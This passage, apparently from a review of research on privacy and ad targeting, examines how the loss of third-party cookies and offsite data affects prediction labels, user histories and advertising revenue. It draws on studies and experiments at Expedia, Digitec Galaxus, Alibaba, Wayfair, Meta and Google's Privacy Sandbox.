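Site visits work better than purchases as labels mainly because they are more common, which is another example of the bias–variance trade-off. Their bias also seems to be small. Anyone who buys online has to go to the shop's site, and *Time-Aware Prospective Modeling of Users for Online Display Advertising* (2019) found that most conversions came after an earlier visit to the advertiser's website. The advantage seemed to disappear in campaigns with hundreds of purchases, although there were only four of those.

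Dalessandro and colleagues suggest that clicks performed so badly because a small group of people does much of the clicking, some clicks are fraudulent, and years of rewarding clicks had produced flashy ads that appealed to the wrong people. In 42 of the campaigns, nobody who clicked bought anything, though this could partly be chance because clicks and purchases are both rare. Even so, it shows how much a company's definition of its labels matters. According to *Challenges and approaches to privacy preserving post-click conversion prediction* (2022), training sets typically record "no purchase" for anyone who did not click. Under that convention, the data from those 42 campaigns would have contained no purchases at all.

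Site visits and purchases are both offsite data, so a tracking ban takes away an ad network's two best labels and leaves the one that did no better than chance.

The study measured all purchases, not specifically incremental ones, which would not have happened without the ad. Clicks are useless for estimating how many people would have bought without the ad, because nobody can click on an ad they have not seen. People can visit the site without seeing the ad, and Dalessandro and colleagues argue that site visits should work for incremental purchases too. They have less evidence for this, and a model that predicts purchases well may not predict which ones are incremental. Suppose that an ad raises one person's chance of buying from 4.9% to 5%, and another's from 0.1% to 0.5%. A perfect purchase model ranks the first person higher, but the ad raises the second person's chance by four times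 as many percentage points.

### Clicks on a shop's own pages

Later studies of other kinds of clicks had less negative results. Bastani used 2.2 million hotel listings that the travel site Expedia had shown in random order, so position did not consistently favour particular hotels. Clicks were about ten times as common as bookings. A model of clicks and a model of bookings were nearly identical, except that higher prices discouraged booking much more than clicking. Ranking hotels by predicted clicks would therefore show people hotels that were too expensive.

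Bastani's two-step method suits an error this simple. On random samples of 10,000 listings, which contained few bookings, it had a higher AUC than a model trained on either label alone. It also closed half the gap between the best simpler method and a model trained on all 2.2 million listings.

The clicks in the two studies mean different things. A person searching for hotels probably already intends to travel, while a person reading the news may click on a banner out of curiosity or by accident.

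Even on a shop's own pages, clicks can be a poor label when purchases are plentiful. Weiss, Rosenbach and Eggenberger (2025) tested this in *Clicks Versus Conversion* at Digitec Galaxus, a large Swiss online retailer. They trained three models to rank the "similar items" on product pages, one using clicks as the label, one using additions to the basket and one using purchases. They trained each model on three million displayed products, 14% to 16% of which had the outcome used as its label.

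They then tested the models on customers for twelve days. The model trained on purchases raised sales value more than five times as much as the model trained on clicks, but slightly reduced clicks. The difference between the two models was statistically significant, but the click model's own gain was not, so the exact ratio means little. The click model did not raise clicks either, apparently because the shop's existing ranking already captured what people click on. The training sets were the same size, so the click model could not benefit from the fact that clicks are usually more plentiful than purchases. However, earlier tests at the same company had found that extra click data no longer helped.

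Expedia and Digitec Galaxus record purchases on their own sites, so they would keep this label even if browsers stopped all tracking between companies. The loss mainly affects ad networks. Wernerfelt and colleagues later tested the switch to clicks in live campaigns on Meta's platforms.

### Blurred labels

From Apple's reports, the ad network in the earlier example learned that somebody in campaign 4207 had bought shoes, but not who. *Statistical Learning from Attribution Sets* (Applebaum, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, 2026) studies what a model can learn from such imprecise labels. For each purchase, the network has a list of clicks that could have led to it, such as all clicks on the same campaign at about the right time.

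The idea behind their method is easiest to see with a single trait. Suppose that each purchase has $k$ candidate clicks, all equally likely to be the right one. The other candidates are ordinary clicks, so the share of candidates with some trait is a mixture:

$$s_{\text{candidates}}=\frac{1}{k}\,s_{\text{buyers}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)s_{\text{all}}$$

If $k=5$, and pages about running account for 20% of all clicks and 24% of the candidates, the equation gives a share of 40% among buyers. The network has learned, without identifying any buyer, that readers of running pages are unusually likely to buy. Applebaum and colleagues apply a more careful version of this subtraction to a model's whole training error, and prove that the resulting estimate is correct on average.

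The price is noise. If the click in position $r$ on the list is the right one with probability $q_r$, the method needs more data by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sum_r q_r^2}$$

With five equally likely clicks, the network needs five times as much data. If the last click is the right one 80% of the time and each of the other four is right 5% of the time, it needs only about 1.5 times as much. But a popular campaign could easily get 1,000 clicks in the period that a randomly delayed report might refer to, and if those are equally likely, the network needs 1,000 times as much data. The method also assumes that the delay between click and purchase is unrelated to who the customer is. That may be wrong if people take longer to decide on expensive shoes.

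In tests, the method beat common shortcuts such as crediting the most likely click, especially when the lists were long or overlapped. The tests used standard image and physics datasets, so its performance on real ads is still unknown.

*Lessons from the AdKDD'21 Privacy-Preserving ML Challenge* (Diemert, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a public contest that used a harsher kind of blurring on real ad data. Criteo, a French advertising company, gave entrants only totals from 88 million displayed ads. For each pair of inputs, such as website and advertiser, a table listed the number of ads, clicks and sales for every combination of values. The organisers added random noise with a standard deviation of 17 to each number. About 0.5% of the ads led to a sale, so a group of 1,000 ads would have about five sales, too few to distinguish from the noise.

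The best entry still came close to a model trained on every individual record. Its log-loss, a measure that penalises confident mistakes heavily, was 2.5% worse for clicks and 2.4% worse for sales. These percentages slightly understate the loss, because even a model that predicts the average for everybody has a log-loss only 45% worse for clicks. In both tasks, the winner lost about 5% of the improvement that the model trained on individual records made over that crude model.

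However, the entrants also had about 88,000 complete records, and the most common successful approach was to train on those and use the totals as extra inputs. Diemert and colleagues conclude that with totals alone, the industry would need either a different reporting system or a breakthrough. An ad network that can still track some of its users also has a small set of complete records, but these come only from people who allow tracking, whereas the contest's were a random sample.

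### Shorter histories

Third-party cookies supplied inputs as well as labels, as *Training Differentially Private Ad Prediction Models with Semi-Sensitive Features* (2024) points out. In *CriteoPrivateAds*, Sebbar, Odic and colleagues (2025) released a log of 100 million ads so that researchers could study the effect of losing cookies. About 80 of the log's roughly 140 inputs describe what people did across different websites, and would be unavailable without third-party cookies.

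Most research on shorter histories concerns recommenders, and much of it comes from the legal question of how much of a person's history a recommender needs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose, a principle called data minimisation.

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure this. They took film ratings from about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films, and trained models on all the ratings from 70% of those people. For each of the others, they kept between 1 and 100 ratings and predicted the ratings they had set aside.

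NDCG scores a ranking from 0 to 1 and gives most credit for putting the best items near the top. A model that finds people with similar tastes had an NDCG of 0.777 with full histories, 0.762 with 15 randomly chosen ratings per person and 0.681 with one. Keeping the most recent ratings, which is roughly what Safari's seven-day limit does, was slightly worse than keeping random ones.

A second model scored about 0.79 whether it had one rating per person or all of them. It predicts user $u$'s rating of film $i$ as

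$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_u+b_i+q_i^{\top}p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $b_u$ adjusts for how generous the user is, $b_i$ is the film's general reputation, and $q_i^{\top}p_u$ is the match between the film and the user's taste. With a single rating, the model has almost nothing on taste, but the film's reputation comes from other people's ratings and is still there. Biega and colleagues found that shortening histories did more harm when they removed the averages from the model. So the stable score may partly reflect a fallback to films that everyone likes.

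The task was also fairly easy, because the models had to rank only about 20 films that each person had chosen to watch, rather than find good films in a catalogue of 20,000.

Some people had large losses that the averages didn't show. Biega and colleagues tried to explain these with six traits, such as the number of films a person had rated and the variety of genres. For the first model, with three ratings per person, the traits explained at most about 10% of the variation, so a company would struggle to predict whose losses would be large.

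### Removing one item at a time

Keeping the same number of items for everyone makes little sense if some people's tastes are harder to predict. Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025), in *What Data is Really Necessary?*, therefore fix the quality and let the amount of data vary. For a person with history $H$, they look for the smallest part $I$ of it that satisfies

$$\frac{R(I)}{R(H)}\ge\eta$$

where $R$ is the quality of the ranking and $\eta$ is the share of quality to preserve. With $\eta=0.98$, the ranking may lose 2% of its quality.

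Checking every possible subset of a long history would take far too long, so the paper proposes a shortcut called greedy removal. It starts with the full history, tries leaving out each item in turn, and permanently removes the one whose absence does the least harm. It repeats this with the remaining items until any further removal would break the limit.

Suppose Ana has watched four films, her full history has a quality of 100, and the algorithm must keep the quality at 98 or above. The quality would be 99.5 without film A, 97 without B, 99.2 without C and 95 without D, so the algorithm removes A. Removing C next would leave 98.3, while removing B or D would leave less than 98, so the algorithm removes C. If removing either of the last two films would also take the quality below 98, the algorithm stops and Ana keeps half of her history.

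Leysen and colleagues tested this on logs from Netflix, the film site MovieLens and a music-listening dataset. They used two models that score each new item by adding up its links to the items in the person's history. The older model, ItemKNN, uses simple similarity measures for these links, while EASE learns the strength of every link from the data and usually predicts better. The table shows the share of histories that remained after greedy removal.

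| Log | EASE, 2% loss allowed | EASE, no loss | ItemKNN, 2% loss allowed | ItemKNN, no loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 49% | 98.5% | 30% | 92.5% |
| MovieLens | 61% | 98.7% | 23% | 99.9% |
| Music | 67% | 97.8% | 49% | 88.2% |

When some loss in recommendation quality was allowed, methods that start with an empty history and add the most useful items sometimes needed even less data. One of them needed only 15.5% of the MovieLens histories for ItemKNN. The amount of "necessary" data therefore depends heavily on the model and on how much loss a company or court will accept.

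How much data is needed also depends on the person. With EASE and a 1% loss, Netflix users with fewer than 88 items in their history needed 78% of them on average, while those with 352 to 440 items needed 46%. The second group still needed more items in total, about 160 to 200 each. Even among people with equally long histories, some could lose far more than others. Leysen and colleagues suspect that varied or unusual tastes explain the difference, but they did not test this.

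The algorithm decides what to remove after examining the whole history, and for the longest Netflix histories it ran the model about 61,000 times per person. A company that never collected the history can't do this, so these results don't show that a privacy rule could halve the available data with a 2% loss. Leysen and colleagues also tried keeping items at random until the ranking was good enough, which is closer to what happens when data goes missing. With EASE and a 1% loss, random selection had to keep about 95% to 98% of the data, compared with 46% to 87% for greedy removal. Even random selection needs the full history to determine when to stop.

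Another weakness is that the measure of quality treats the model's own ranking from the full history as the truth. Leysen and colleagues, following earlier work, did this because one person's log contains too few films to show reliably whether a ranking suits that person. The film the model ranked first counted as the most relevant, the second as slightly less relevant, and so on.

By this standard the full history is perfect by definition, so a shorter one can at best equal it. "No loss" requires the model to reproduce the top of its old list in exactly the same order, even though a user would hardly notice if the films in 40th and 41st place swapped. This strict requirement helps explain why EASE needed nearly all the data.

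To check the method, the researchers set aside 20% of each test user's history and measured how well the shortened histories predicted it. For EASE on Netflix with a 2% loss allowed, greedy removal preserved 98.2% of the original NDCG on these hidden items and about 97% of the recall, the share of hidden items that appear near the top of the list. This is good evidence for the averages, but not for any individual user's results. In one case, using ItemKNN and keeping each person's least popular items first, the shortened histories predicted the hidden items about 1% better than the full ones.

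### Location and behaviour in ad targeting

A better prediction may not change what a company chooses to show. *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization* (Mosaffa and Rafieian, 2026) measures the value of inputs by the choices they lead to. It uses a 2015 log from a large mobile ad network in Asia, whose auctions were partly random. An ad with twice the score of another was twice as likely to appear.

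This randomness lets the researchers estimate how a different targeting rule would have performed. They keep the cases where the network happened to show the ad the new rule would have chosen, and give more weight to those that were less likely to occur. The reweighting is the same as for untracked buyers, but here the auction's rules set the probabilities, so it does not need the doubtful assumption about who allows tracking.

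| Inputs | Estimated gain in click rate |
|---|---|
| Context only, such as the app and the time of day | 20.4% |
| Context and location | 28.7% |
| Context and past behaviour | 30.3% |
| All of these | 41.5% |

Losing both location and behaviour would halve the gain from targeting, lowering the click rate by 15%. The loss depends on how much data the network has about a person. For people who had seen only one or two ads, behaviour added little and most of the gain came from location. For those who had seen between about 5 and 25 ads, the two worked best together. Beyond about 25 ads, location added almost nothing, because past behaviour already reflected the same preferences.

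These are the network's gains in clicks. In the 58 older campaigns, a model that was good at finding clickers did not help find buyers, so an advertiser cannot assume its sales would follow the same pattern.

### Limits of offline tests

Biega et al. and Leysen et al. trained their models on other people's full data, then shortened only the test users' histories. This is a fair test of what happens when a few people delete their histories. When a browser deletes everyone's histories, the model also has less training data, as in Korganbekova and Zuber's study of Wayfair.

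Accuracy scores can also miss errors that cost money. *Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions* (2015) criticises standard measures for ignoring how ad systems use predictions. If a model doubles every predicted purchase rate, the ranking of people and the AUC stay the same, but the shoe shop's bid rises from 2 cents per impression to 4. Sebbar and colleagues consider AUC a poor guide to bidding models for this reason. Models trained on a proxy are especially likely to predict rates that are too high or too low overall, though Dalessandro and colleagues note that a small number of purchases is enough to rescale the predictions.

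The people in a log may also differ from the people whose data is missing. Dalessandro and colleagues could study only browsers that had kept a cookie for at least two days, which they estimated were 60% to 90% of the total. The labels in Criteo's newer log come from Chrome users with third-party cookies, and Sebbar and colleagues warn that these labels may not represent other traffic.

Finally, the behaviour in a log is only a proxy for usefulness. People can only watch, click or buy what they come across, often because an earlier recommender showed it to them. If Netflix promoted a thriller to Ana and she watched it, a new model gets credit for predicting that. But if the new model suggests a documentary that Netflix never showed her, the test counts it as a mistake, even if she would have loved it. A model with less data about Ana will usually make more suggestions that are missing from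 her log, and the log does not show which of them are bad.

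## Controlled experiments that take data away from live systems

A company can learn how people respond to suggestions missing from its logs only by making those suggestions. It can do this in an A/B test that removes data from the system for one of the two groups. Alibaba and Wayfair have removed inputs in such tests, Meta has removed a label, and Google has removed third-party cookies, which can supply inputs, labels and measures of success.

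### Alibaba's home page without personal data

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports the most drastic of these tests, which covered 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the largest online shopping platform in China, where three of the five authors worked. For some customers, the home page's recommender could no longer use personal data such as demographics, past browsing and past purchases, but it still had data on the products and sellers. According to a 2023 article of the same title from USC Marshall, then Sun's business school, half of the customers were in this group.

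In their abstract, Sun and colleagues report "a very sharp decrease" in clicks and sales but give no percentages. CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Sun now teaches, reports that the share of recommended products that people clicked on fell by 75.3%, the number of transactions by 86% and the value of sales by 81.1%. USC Marshall gives figures of 75% for clicks and 81% for sales value.

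The number of different products recommended on the home page also fell, from about 4 million to about 280,000, and 1,000 of them filled 90% of the slots. Small sellers lost the most, according to CKGSB's figures.

| Sellers | Change in page views | Change in sales value |
|---|---|---|
| All | −33.6% | −81.1% |
| Small and medium-sized | −54% | −90% |
| Leading | −27% | −79% |

If the last two rows cover every seller, smaller sellers' share of sales fell from roughly a fifth to a tenth. USC Marshall's article describes the effect on large merchants as insignificant, which is hard to reconcile with a 79% fall. The description may only mean that large merchants lost less than smaller ones.

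In this case, clicks were a good guide to the fall in transactions. If page views count the recommended products that people looked at, total clicks fell by about 84% (0.247 × 0.664 = 0.164), close to the 86% fall in transactions. Transactions therefore fell mainly because people saw so little they wanted to click on, and those who did click bought about as often as before.

An 81% loss is probably near the worst case, because the fallback was crude. It gave nearly all of the home page's space to 1,000 products, which more or less turned the page into a bestseller list. Engineers designing for unknown visitors could have varied the products more or, if the rules allowed it, used each visitor's clicks from the past few minutes. They had little chance to improve the fallback during the experiment, which lasted only seven hours according to Korganbekova and Zuber.

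The experiment was also short, so the long-term effect is hard to guess. Over several months, customers might have learned to search for what they wanted or left for another shop. Neither business school specifies whether the 81% covers all of these customers' purchases or only those that began on the home page. If it covers only those that began on the home page, customers may have made some of the missing purchases through the search box.

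USC Marshall reports that browsing and purchases fell most among women, people from smaller towns and newer customers. The larger drop among newer customers is surprising because they have less history to lose. Perhaps they depended more on the home page because they did not yet know the site well.

### Wayfair's bestseller rankings

A similar change had far smaller effects at Wayfair, the furniture retailer. From January 2020 to December 2021, Korganbekova and Zuber (a Wayfair employee) randomly assigned 9 million customers to two groups. One group saw products ranked based on what each customer had clicked on, put in the basket or bought in the same category. The other saw the bestsellers first, even when Wayfair had their history.

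A bestseller list would put the 50 most popular dining chairs at the top, but in the personalised group their median position was 74, which is on the second page. Less popular chairs typically moved up by 241 places.

The table shows what personalisation did for the 635,267 people who looked for dining chairs.

| Outcome | Effect of personalised ranking |
|---|---|
| Odds of clicking on anything | No detectable change |
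| Odds of putting something in the basket | +1.1% |
| Odds of buying | +1.4% |
| Number of purchases | +2.4% |
| Revenue | +2.1% |
| Profit | +1.5% |

The measure in the first row could barely rise, because the regression behind it implies that about 95% of people clicked on something under either ranking. An analyst who had only that row would have concluded that personalisation did nothing. This is the ceiling on engagement that Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar described in their model of popular and niche items. Clicks did not show the smaller difference between a decent ranking and a better one. They showed the damage at Alibaba because the home page had become so bad that people stopped clicking.

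Wayfair customers in the personalised group were also 2% to 4% more likely to buy from the same category again within periods of 30 to 500 days, although not within the first week. Many customers buy one or two chairs and come back for the rest, so a second purchase is a reasonable sign that they liked the first.

The evidence on returns is weaker than the paper's headline 10% reduction suggests. That figure applies only to products that the algorithm had moved up for the particular customer, where the estimates imply that the return rate fell from about 6.1% to 5.6%. Customers in the same group returned other products as often as the bestseller group did. Korganbekova and Zuber assigned the rankings at random, but customers chose what to buy, and someone who buys a chair similar to ones they have already studied may be less likely to return it however they found it.

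Small sellers gained the most from personalised ranking. Those with below-median past revenue earned about 20% more, and their products were more likely to appear on the first two pages. Korganbekova and Zuber also used image-recognition software to measure how much each product looked like others in its category, and found that products in the middle of the scale gained most from personalisation. They suggest that the most unusual products gained less because people who want them already know which words to search for.

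Jin (2024), in *Discussion of Korganbekova & Kuber "Balancing User Privacy and Personalization"*, asks why profit rose by 1.5% in one analysis but did not change significantly in another. The first analysis covers everyone who looked for chairs, and the second covers only products that people bought. Both results could be right if personalisation led to more purchases without making each one more profitable. In that case, the algorithm was not steering people towards high-margin products, a practice that worries regulators.

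Wayfair lost about 2% of revenue, while Alibaba lost about 81% of sales. One reason for the difference is that a person who searches Wayfair for dining chairs has already told the company most of what it needs to know, while a person who opens Alibaba's home page has not asked for anything. Wayfair's customers can also narrow the list with filters. Wayfair's groups saw identical rankings on their first visit, when there was no history to use, and the median customer made only two visits. On later visits, the algorithm personalised at most about the first 72 positions. The Wayfair result is therefore an average that includes many visits where personalisation changed nothing.

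### Simulating Safari's limit

Browsers shorten the histories that personalisation uses rather than switching personalisation off. Korganbekova and Zuber estimated the effect of shorter histories separately, by simulation. To imitate Safari's seven-day limit, they kept only the last seven days of each person's browsing, retrained Wayfair's algorithm on that data and produced the rankings it would have shown. They then used a model of shoppers to predict how people would respond.

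In the model, a shopper sees the price, picture and rating of each chair on the page, but has to click to learn the rest. After each click, the shopper updates their expectations about the other chairs, then clicks again, scrolls down, buys or leaves. Korganbekova and Zuber fitted the model to data from their experiments and checked it against a brief change to Chrome's privacy settings in 2020.

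With a seven-day limit, most returning furniture shoppers would look new unless they logged in, because the median gap between visits was eight days. In the simulation, the algorithm's accuracy fell by nearly half. Korganbekova and Zuber estimated that consumer welfare, which is roughly what a purchase is worth to the shopper minus its price and the effort of searching, fell by 30%, from $25 to $18 per person. Small sellers lost 8.6% of their revenue, while large ones were nearly unaffected. Price-sensitive shoppers who found searching tiresome did worst, since they gave up sooner or settled for a product they liked less.

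The 30% loss and the 2% in the experiment measure different things. Welfare counts only the shopper's gain, and $7 is about 2% of the $350 price of a median chair. The simulated figure also depends on assumptions about how people search, and a draft from June 2024 gives it as 30% in one place and 19% in another.

The limit would affect only some people. Among those who looked for dining chairs, 38% logged in at least once, and Wayfair recognised another 38% only by their cookies. It never recognised the remaining 24%. Wayfair had much less data to lose in its app, where 84% logged in.

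Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated their proposed remedy, which predicts who is using an unknown device. It recovered up to 56% of the welfare that shoppers had lost and up to 73% of small sellers' lost revenue. Jin points out that this simulation breaks only the link between a person's devices, and asks which real privacy rule that corresponds to. The 56% may therefore not apply to Safari's limit, which deletes records of old visits on a single device. Shriver, in *Discussion of "Balancing User Privacy and Personalization"*, calls the method "no silver bullet" and objects that an algorithm that can reliably recognise people leaves them with no effective privacy.

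The model holds everything except the rankings fixed. Jin lists several things that might change in practice. Shoppers could adjust their browser settings for a shop they like, which would reduce the harm. Small sellers could also buy more sponsored places on the site, which would help them keep their place in the rankings but cost them money.

Wernerfelt and colleagues describe the effects of one more experiment of this type as economically meaningful. In it, Lei, Chen and Sen (2023) restricted the data behind a search engine's suggestions and measured how often people clicked on them.

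### Training on clicks at Meta

Wernerfelt and colleagues tested what happens when an ad network loses a label. For one week in autumn 2021, they took Facebook and Instagram campaigns that Meta was optimising for purchases and had it optimise a small part of each for clicks instead. Their main results cover 70,909 campaigns from more than 160 countries.

Suppose the shoe shop's campaign was one of them. The experiment assigned people at random twice. First, it put 5% of the shop's target audience in a purchase group and another 5% in a click group, and gave each group 5% of the budget. Within the purchase group, Meta showed the ad to people it expected to buy shoes, and within the click group, it showed the same ad to people it expected to click.

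Within each group, Meta then withheld the ad from a random tenth of the people. When the shop won an auction to reach one of them, Meta showed the runner-up's ad instead. Without this holdout, a count of buyers would favour whichever method was better at finding people who were going to buy anyway. The split into groups allows a comparison of the two methods for the same shop with the same ads.

Let $N_E$ and $N_H$ be the numbers of people in the exposed and held-back parts of a group, $C_E$ and $C_H$ the numbers who bought, and $d$ the amount spent. The number of incremental customers per dollar is

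$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{d}\left(C_E-C_H\,\frac{N_E}{N_H}\right)$$

The fraction scales the held-back buyers up to the size of the exposed group. The effect of losing the label is $\hat\tau_{\text{click}}-\hat\tau_{\text{purchase}}$.

This estimate is nearly useless for a single campaign. In the median campaign's purchase group, 7 of about 6,900 exposed people bought and none of about 770 held-back people did, which suggests 7 incremental customers. If one held-back person had bought, the formula would have subtracted 9, and the estimate of −2 would have suggested that the ad drove customers away.

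Wernerfelt and colleagues therefore pooled the campaigns. They treat each campaign's estimate $X_i$ as its true effect $\theta_i$ plus noise of known size, and assume that the true effects come from some common distribution $g$:

$$X_i\sim N(\theta_i,\sigma_i^2),\qquad \theta_i\sim g$$

A computer then looks for the shape of $g$ that makes the observed estimates most likely. It chooses from a very flexible family of curves, because a few campaigns did far better than the rest and a normal curve would have fitted badly. The method can separate the real variation between campaigns from the noise, though it cannot show the true effect for the shoe shop. For instance, more than a quarter of the raw estimates were below zero, but under the fitted curve only about 4.5% of true effects are.

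Pooling also lowers the main result, the estimated increase in the cost of an incremental customer without the purchase label, from 55% using the raw medians to 31%.

### From 6.2 customers to $49.93

With purchases as the label, the median campaign paid $38.16 for each incremental customer, so $1,000 bought 26.2 of them. The median loss from switching to clicks was 6.2 customers per $1,000. Subtracting one from the other gives

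$$26.2-6.2=20.0,\qquad \frac{\$1{,}000}{20.0}\approx\$50$$

or $49.93 before rounding. A 24% fall in customers is the same thing as a 31% rise in the cost of each one. At the median weekly budget of $1,259, an advertiser would gain about 25 customers a week instead of 33. The calculation combines the medians of two distributions, and the campaign with the median loss need not be the one with the median cost, so $49.93 is best read as the cost to a hypothetical typical advertiser.

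About 90% of campaigns did worse when ads were targeted using clicks instead of purchases. The other 10% or so would have gained more customers with clicks. Wernerfelt and colleagues think these exceptions occur because a model trained on purchases can spend money on people who were going to buy anyway, while targeting likely clickers reaches a wider range of people.

| Campaigns | Incremental customers per $1,000 | Loss with clicks | Cost of each, purchases | Cost of each, clicks | Increase |
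|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sample | 26.2 | 6.2 | $38.16 | $49.93 | 31% |
| Smaller advertisers | 80.9 | 17.6 | $12.37 | $15.82 | 28% |
| Larger advertisers | 13.5 | 3.8 | $74.06 | $103.03 | 39% |
| Main sample, six months later | 8.9 | 2.4 | $112.69 | $154.77 | 37% |
| Broader sample with less successful campaigns | 13.5 | 2.6 | $74.13 | $92.23 | 24% |

Wernerfelt and colleagues conclude that losing offsite data "disproportionately hurts small scale advertisers". This is true of the number of customers lost. Advertisers who had spent less than about $13,500 in the previous eight weeks lost 17.6 customers per $1,000 of advertising, while larger ones lost 3.8. In percentage terms, however, the larger advertisers lost more. The smaller ones had more customers to lose because their ads worked much better to begin with, perhaps because each extra dollar of advertising achieves less than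 the one before. Wernerfelt and colleagues prefer the absolute figures because a ratio of two medians can shift when either median changes, though a shop owner deciding whether the business can survive might reasonably care about both measures.

The fourth row covers purchases in a single week, six months after the experiment. It suggests that the customers found using the purchase label were not merely people who bought once and regretted it. However, nobody measured what happened in between, and some of these customers may have come back because they saw later ads.

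The main sample leaves out campaigns too small to meet Meta's recommended minimum of fifty conversions a week. The last row includes many of them, for a total of 150,757 campaigns, and the loss shrinks to 24%. Adding another 33,416 campaigns with no recorded purchases, and assuming that the ads and the switch had no effect on them, lowers the loss to 18%. This fits the trade-off between bias and variance, since a model that had hardly any purchases to learn from is harmed less when they are removed.

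Another reason for the smaller loss may be how Wernerfelt and colleagues chose their main sample. They kept a campaign only if its purchase group had recorded at least three conversions, but set no such requirement for the click group. This favoured campaigns whose purchase group had done well by chance. If the two methods worked equally well and both groups could expect four buyers, the purchase group would average about 4.8 buyers among the campaigns that passed the filter, and the click group 4. With seven expected buyers, the bias almost disappears. Wernerfelt and colleagues got similar results when they used only campaigns with more than 50 buyers, so the filter cannot explain most of the 31%.

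Two of the paper's four authors worked for Meta during the research, and one owned its stock. Meta has an interest in showing that offsite data is valuable. It could review the paper for confidential information but had no right to block publication over the results. Meta told advertisers about the test and let them opt out. Of the accounts that saw the notice, 94% stayed in, so it is unlikely that only enthusiasts took part.

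### What the Meta experiment left in place

The experiment changed only the label. Meta kept using offsite data as an input in the click group, because removing it completely from the models was impractical. It also kept recording purchases in both groups so the researchers could measure the loss. An advertiser who lost the data as a label, an input and a means of measurement would probably do worse than these figures suggest. However, the click group used a simpler model than Meta's normal one for clicks. In a separate test, this simpler model raised the cost per purchase by 10%, so it may account for a small part of the measured loss.

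The experiment also shows what happens when one advertiser switches while the rest don't. If only the shoe shop loses its purchase label, its rivals can still identify likely buyers and outbid it for them. The price of reaching those buyers may fall if every shop loses the label, because nobody can then tell which people are worth a high bid. Some advertisers might also leave, and Meta would have a strong reason to develop a better signal than clicks.

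*The Impact of Privacy Measures on Online Advertising Market*, by Alcobendas, Kobayashi and colleagues, estimates the market-wide effect of a complete ban on third-party cookies. It uses bids from Yahoo's banner-ad auctions to work out how much each ad slot was worth to advertisers, and then simulates the ban. In the simulation, publishers, the websites that sell the space, lost 40% of their revenue, while advertisers lost 18% of their surplus, the value they get from ads beyond what they pay. Lower ad prices would explain the smaller loss to advertisers. The kind of data lost differs from that at Meta, and the result depends on a model of bidding, but it shows why one shop's loss is a poor guide to what a rule for everyone would cost.

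### Why clicks looked less useless than in older tests

In the 58 older banner campaigns, models trained on clicks were no better than chance at finding buyers. At Meta, however, ads optimised for clicks brought in about three quarters as many incremental customers as ads optimised for purchases. Does this mean clicks have become a good label?

It might not, because the Meta experiment had no group in which the ads went to random people. The shop had already chosen a target audience and designed an ad, and both would bring in some customers whatever Meta optimised for. If random delivery had produced 19 customers per $1,000, optimising for clicks would have added one customer and optimising for purchases seven. The older study measured only how well each model could pick out buyers, so the ad and the audience didn't raise its click models' scores.

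Price also matters. With the same share of the budget, the median click group reached about 8,400 people and the median purchase group about 6,900. People who seem likely to buy are probably more expensive to reach, since other advertisers want them too. The median numbers of buyers, 5 and 7, suggest that roughly 0.06% of the people in a typical click group bought something, compared with 0.10% in a purchase group. Using clicks led Meta to people who were less likely to buy, but the shop could afford to reach more of them. The AUC and lift scores in the older study did not account for prices.

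The two studies also counted different purchases. Dalessandro and colleagues counted every sale, while Wernerfelt and colleagues counted only sales that the ad had caused. Counting only those sales reduces the advantage of a model that is good at finding people who were already about to buy.

Finally, Meta's click model had far more data about each person than a 2011 cookie provided, including some from past purchases. The clicks may also have been more meaningful. Meta was optimising for clicks on links that take people out of the app, and its users have accounts, so bots and stray clicks may have been less of a problem than on old banner ads. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

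### Ads without third-party cookies

While Google still planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, it ran a public experiment supervised by the British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Chrome randomly assigned a small share of its users to one of three groups. One group kept the cookies, one lost them, and one had the Privacy Sandbox tools in place of cookies. The first group was 1% of traffic and the Sandbox group was 0.75%, according to slides by Johnson, an economist at Boston University. Outside companies and researchers could see which group a browser belonged to and so run their own comparisons.

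*Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi, 2025) examined more than 200 million ad impressions on over 5,000 publishers' sites. Removing cookies reduced the publishers' revenue by 29.1%, and Google's Privacy Sandbox recovered only 4.2% of that loss. Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?* describes the version later published in *PNAS*, which covers about 60 million users. It puts the revenue loss at about 35% overall and 66% in the European Union, and names the Center for Industry Self-Regulation as the study's funder.

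The 29% and 35% figures are consistent. According to MediaCat's *Study: Google's Sandbox won't save publisher profits*, the 29% figure covers all impressions, including those from people who already had no third-party cookies, while the 35% figure covers only impressions from people who had them.

Google and other advertising companies published their own results from 2024. Google (2024) reported separate figures for Ad Manager, its system for larger publishers, and AdSense, which many smaller sites use. Digiday summarised tests by Criteo and by Index Exchange, which runs auctions for ad space. Criteo's test covered 1,200 publishers and 18,000 advertisers over eight weeks. The higher of the two Criteo figures comes from PPC Land's *Criteo's testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox raises concerns about publisher revenue*.

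| Test | Measure | No cookies, no Sandbox | Sandbox instead of cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Publisher revenue | −29.1% | −27.9% |
| Google, AdSense | Publisher revenue from automated sales | −21% | −18% |
| Google, Ad Manager | Publisher revenue from automated sales | −34% | −20% |
| Index Exchange | Price per impression | | −33% |
| Criteo | Publisher revenue | | −60%, or up to −78% |

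### Why the losses range from a fifth to four fifths

The results differ partly because the tests counted different companies' money. Criteo built its business on retargeting, which means showing a shop's ads to people who have already visited its site. This depends on recognising those people elsewhere, so when Criteo can't, it has little reason to bid. But a publisher can still sell the slot to another advertiser, such as a car maker that wants to reach anyone reading about cars. Gu and colleagues had data from a company that manages ads for thousands of publishers, so their figures include many of these replacement sales.

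Low adoption also hurt the Sandbox. In Criteo's test, Google's market share rose from 23% to 83%, apparently because few of its competitors had connected their systems to the Sandbox. Publishers that relied on other companies had almost no buyers using it. This may be why the Sandbox recovered around 40% of the loss on Google's own Ad Manager but only about 4% in the study by Gu and colleagues.

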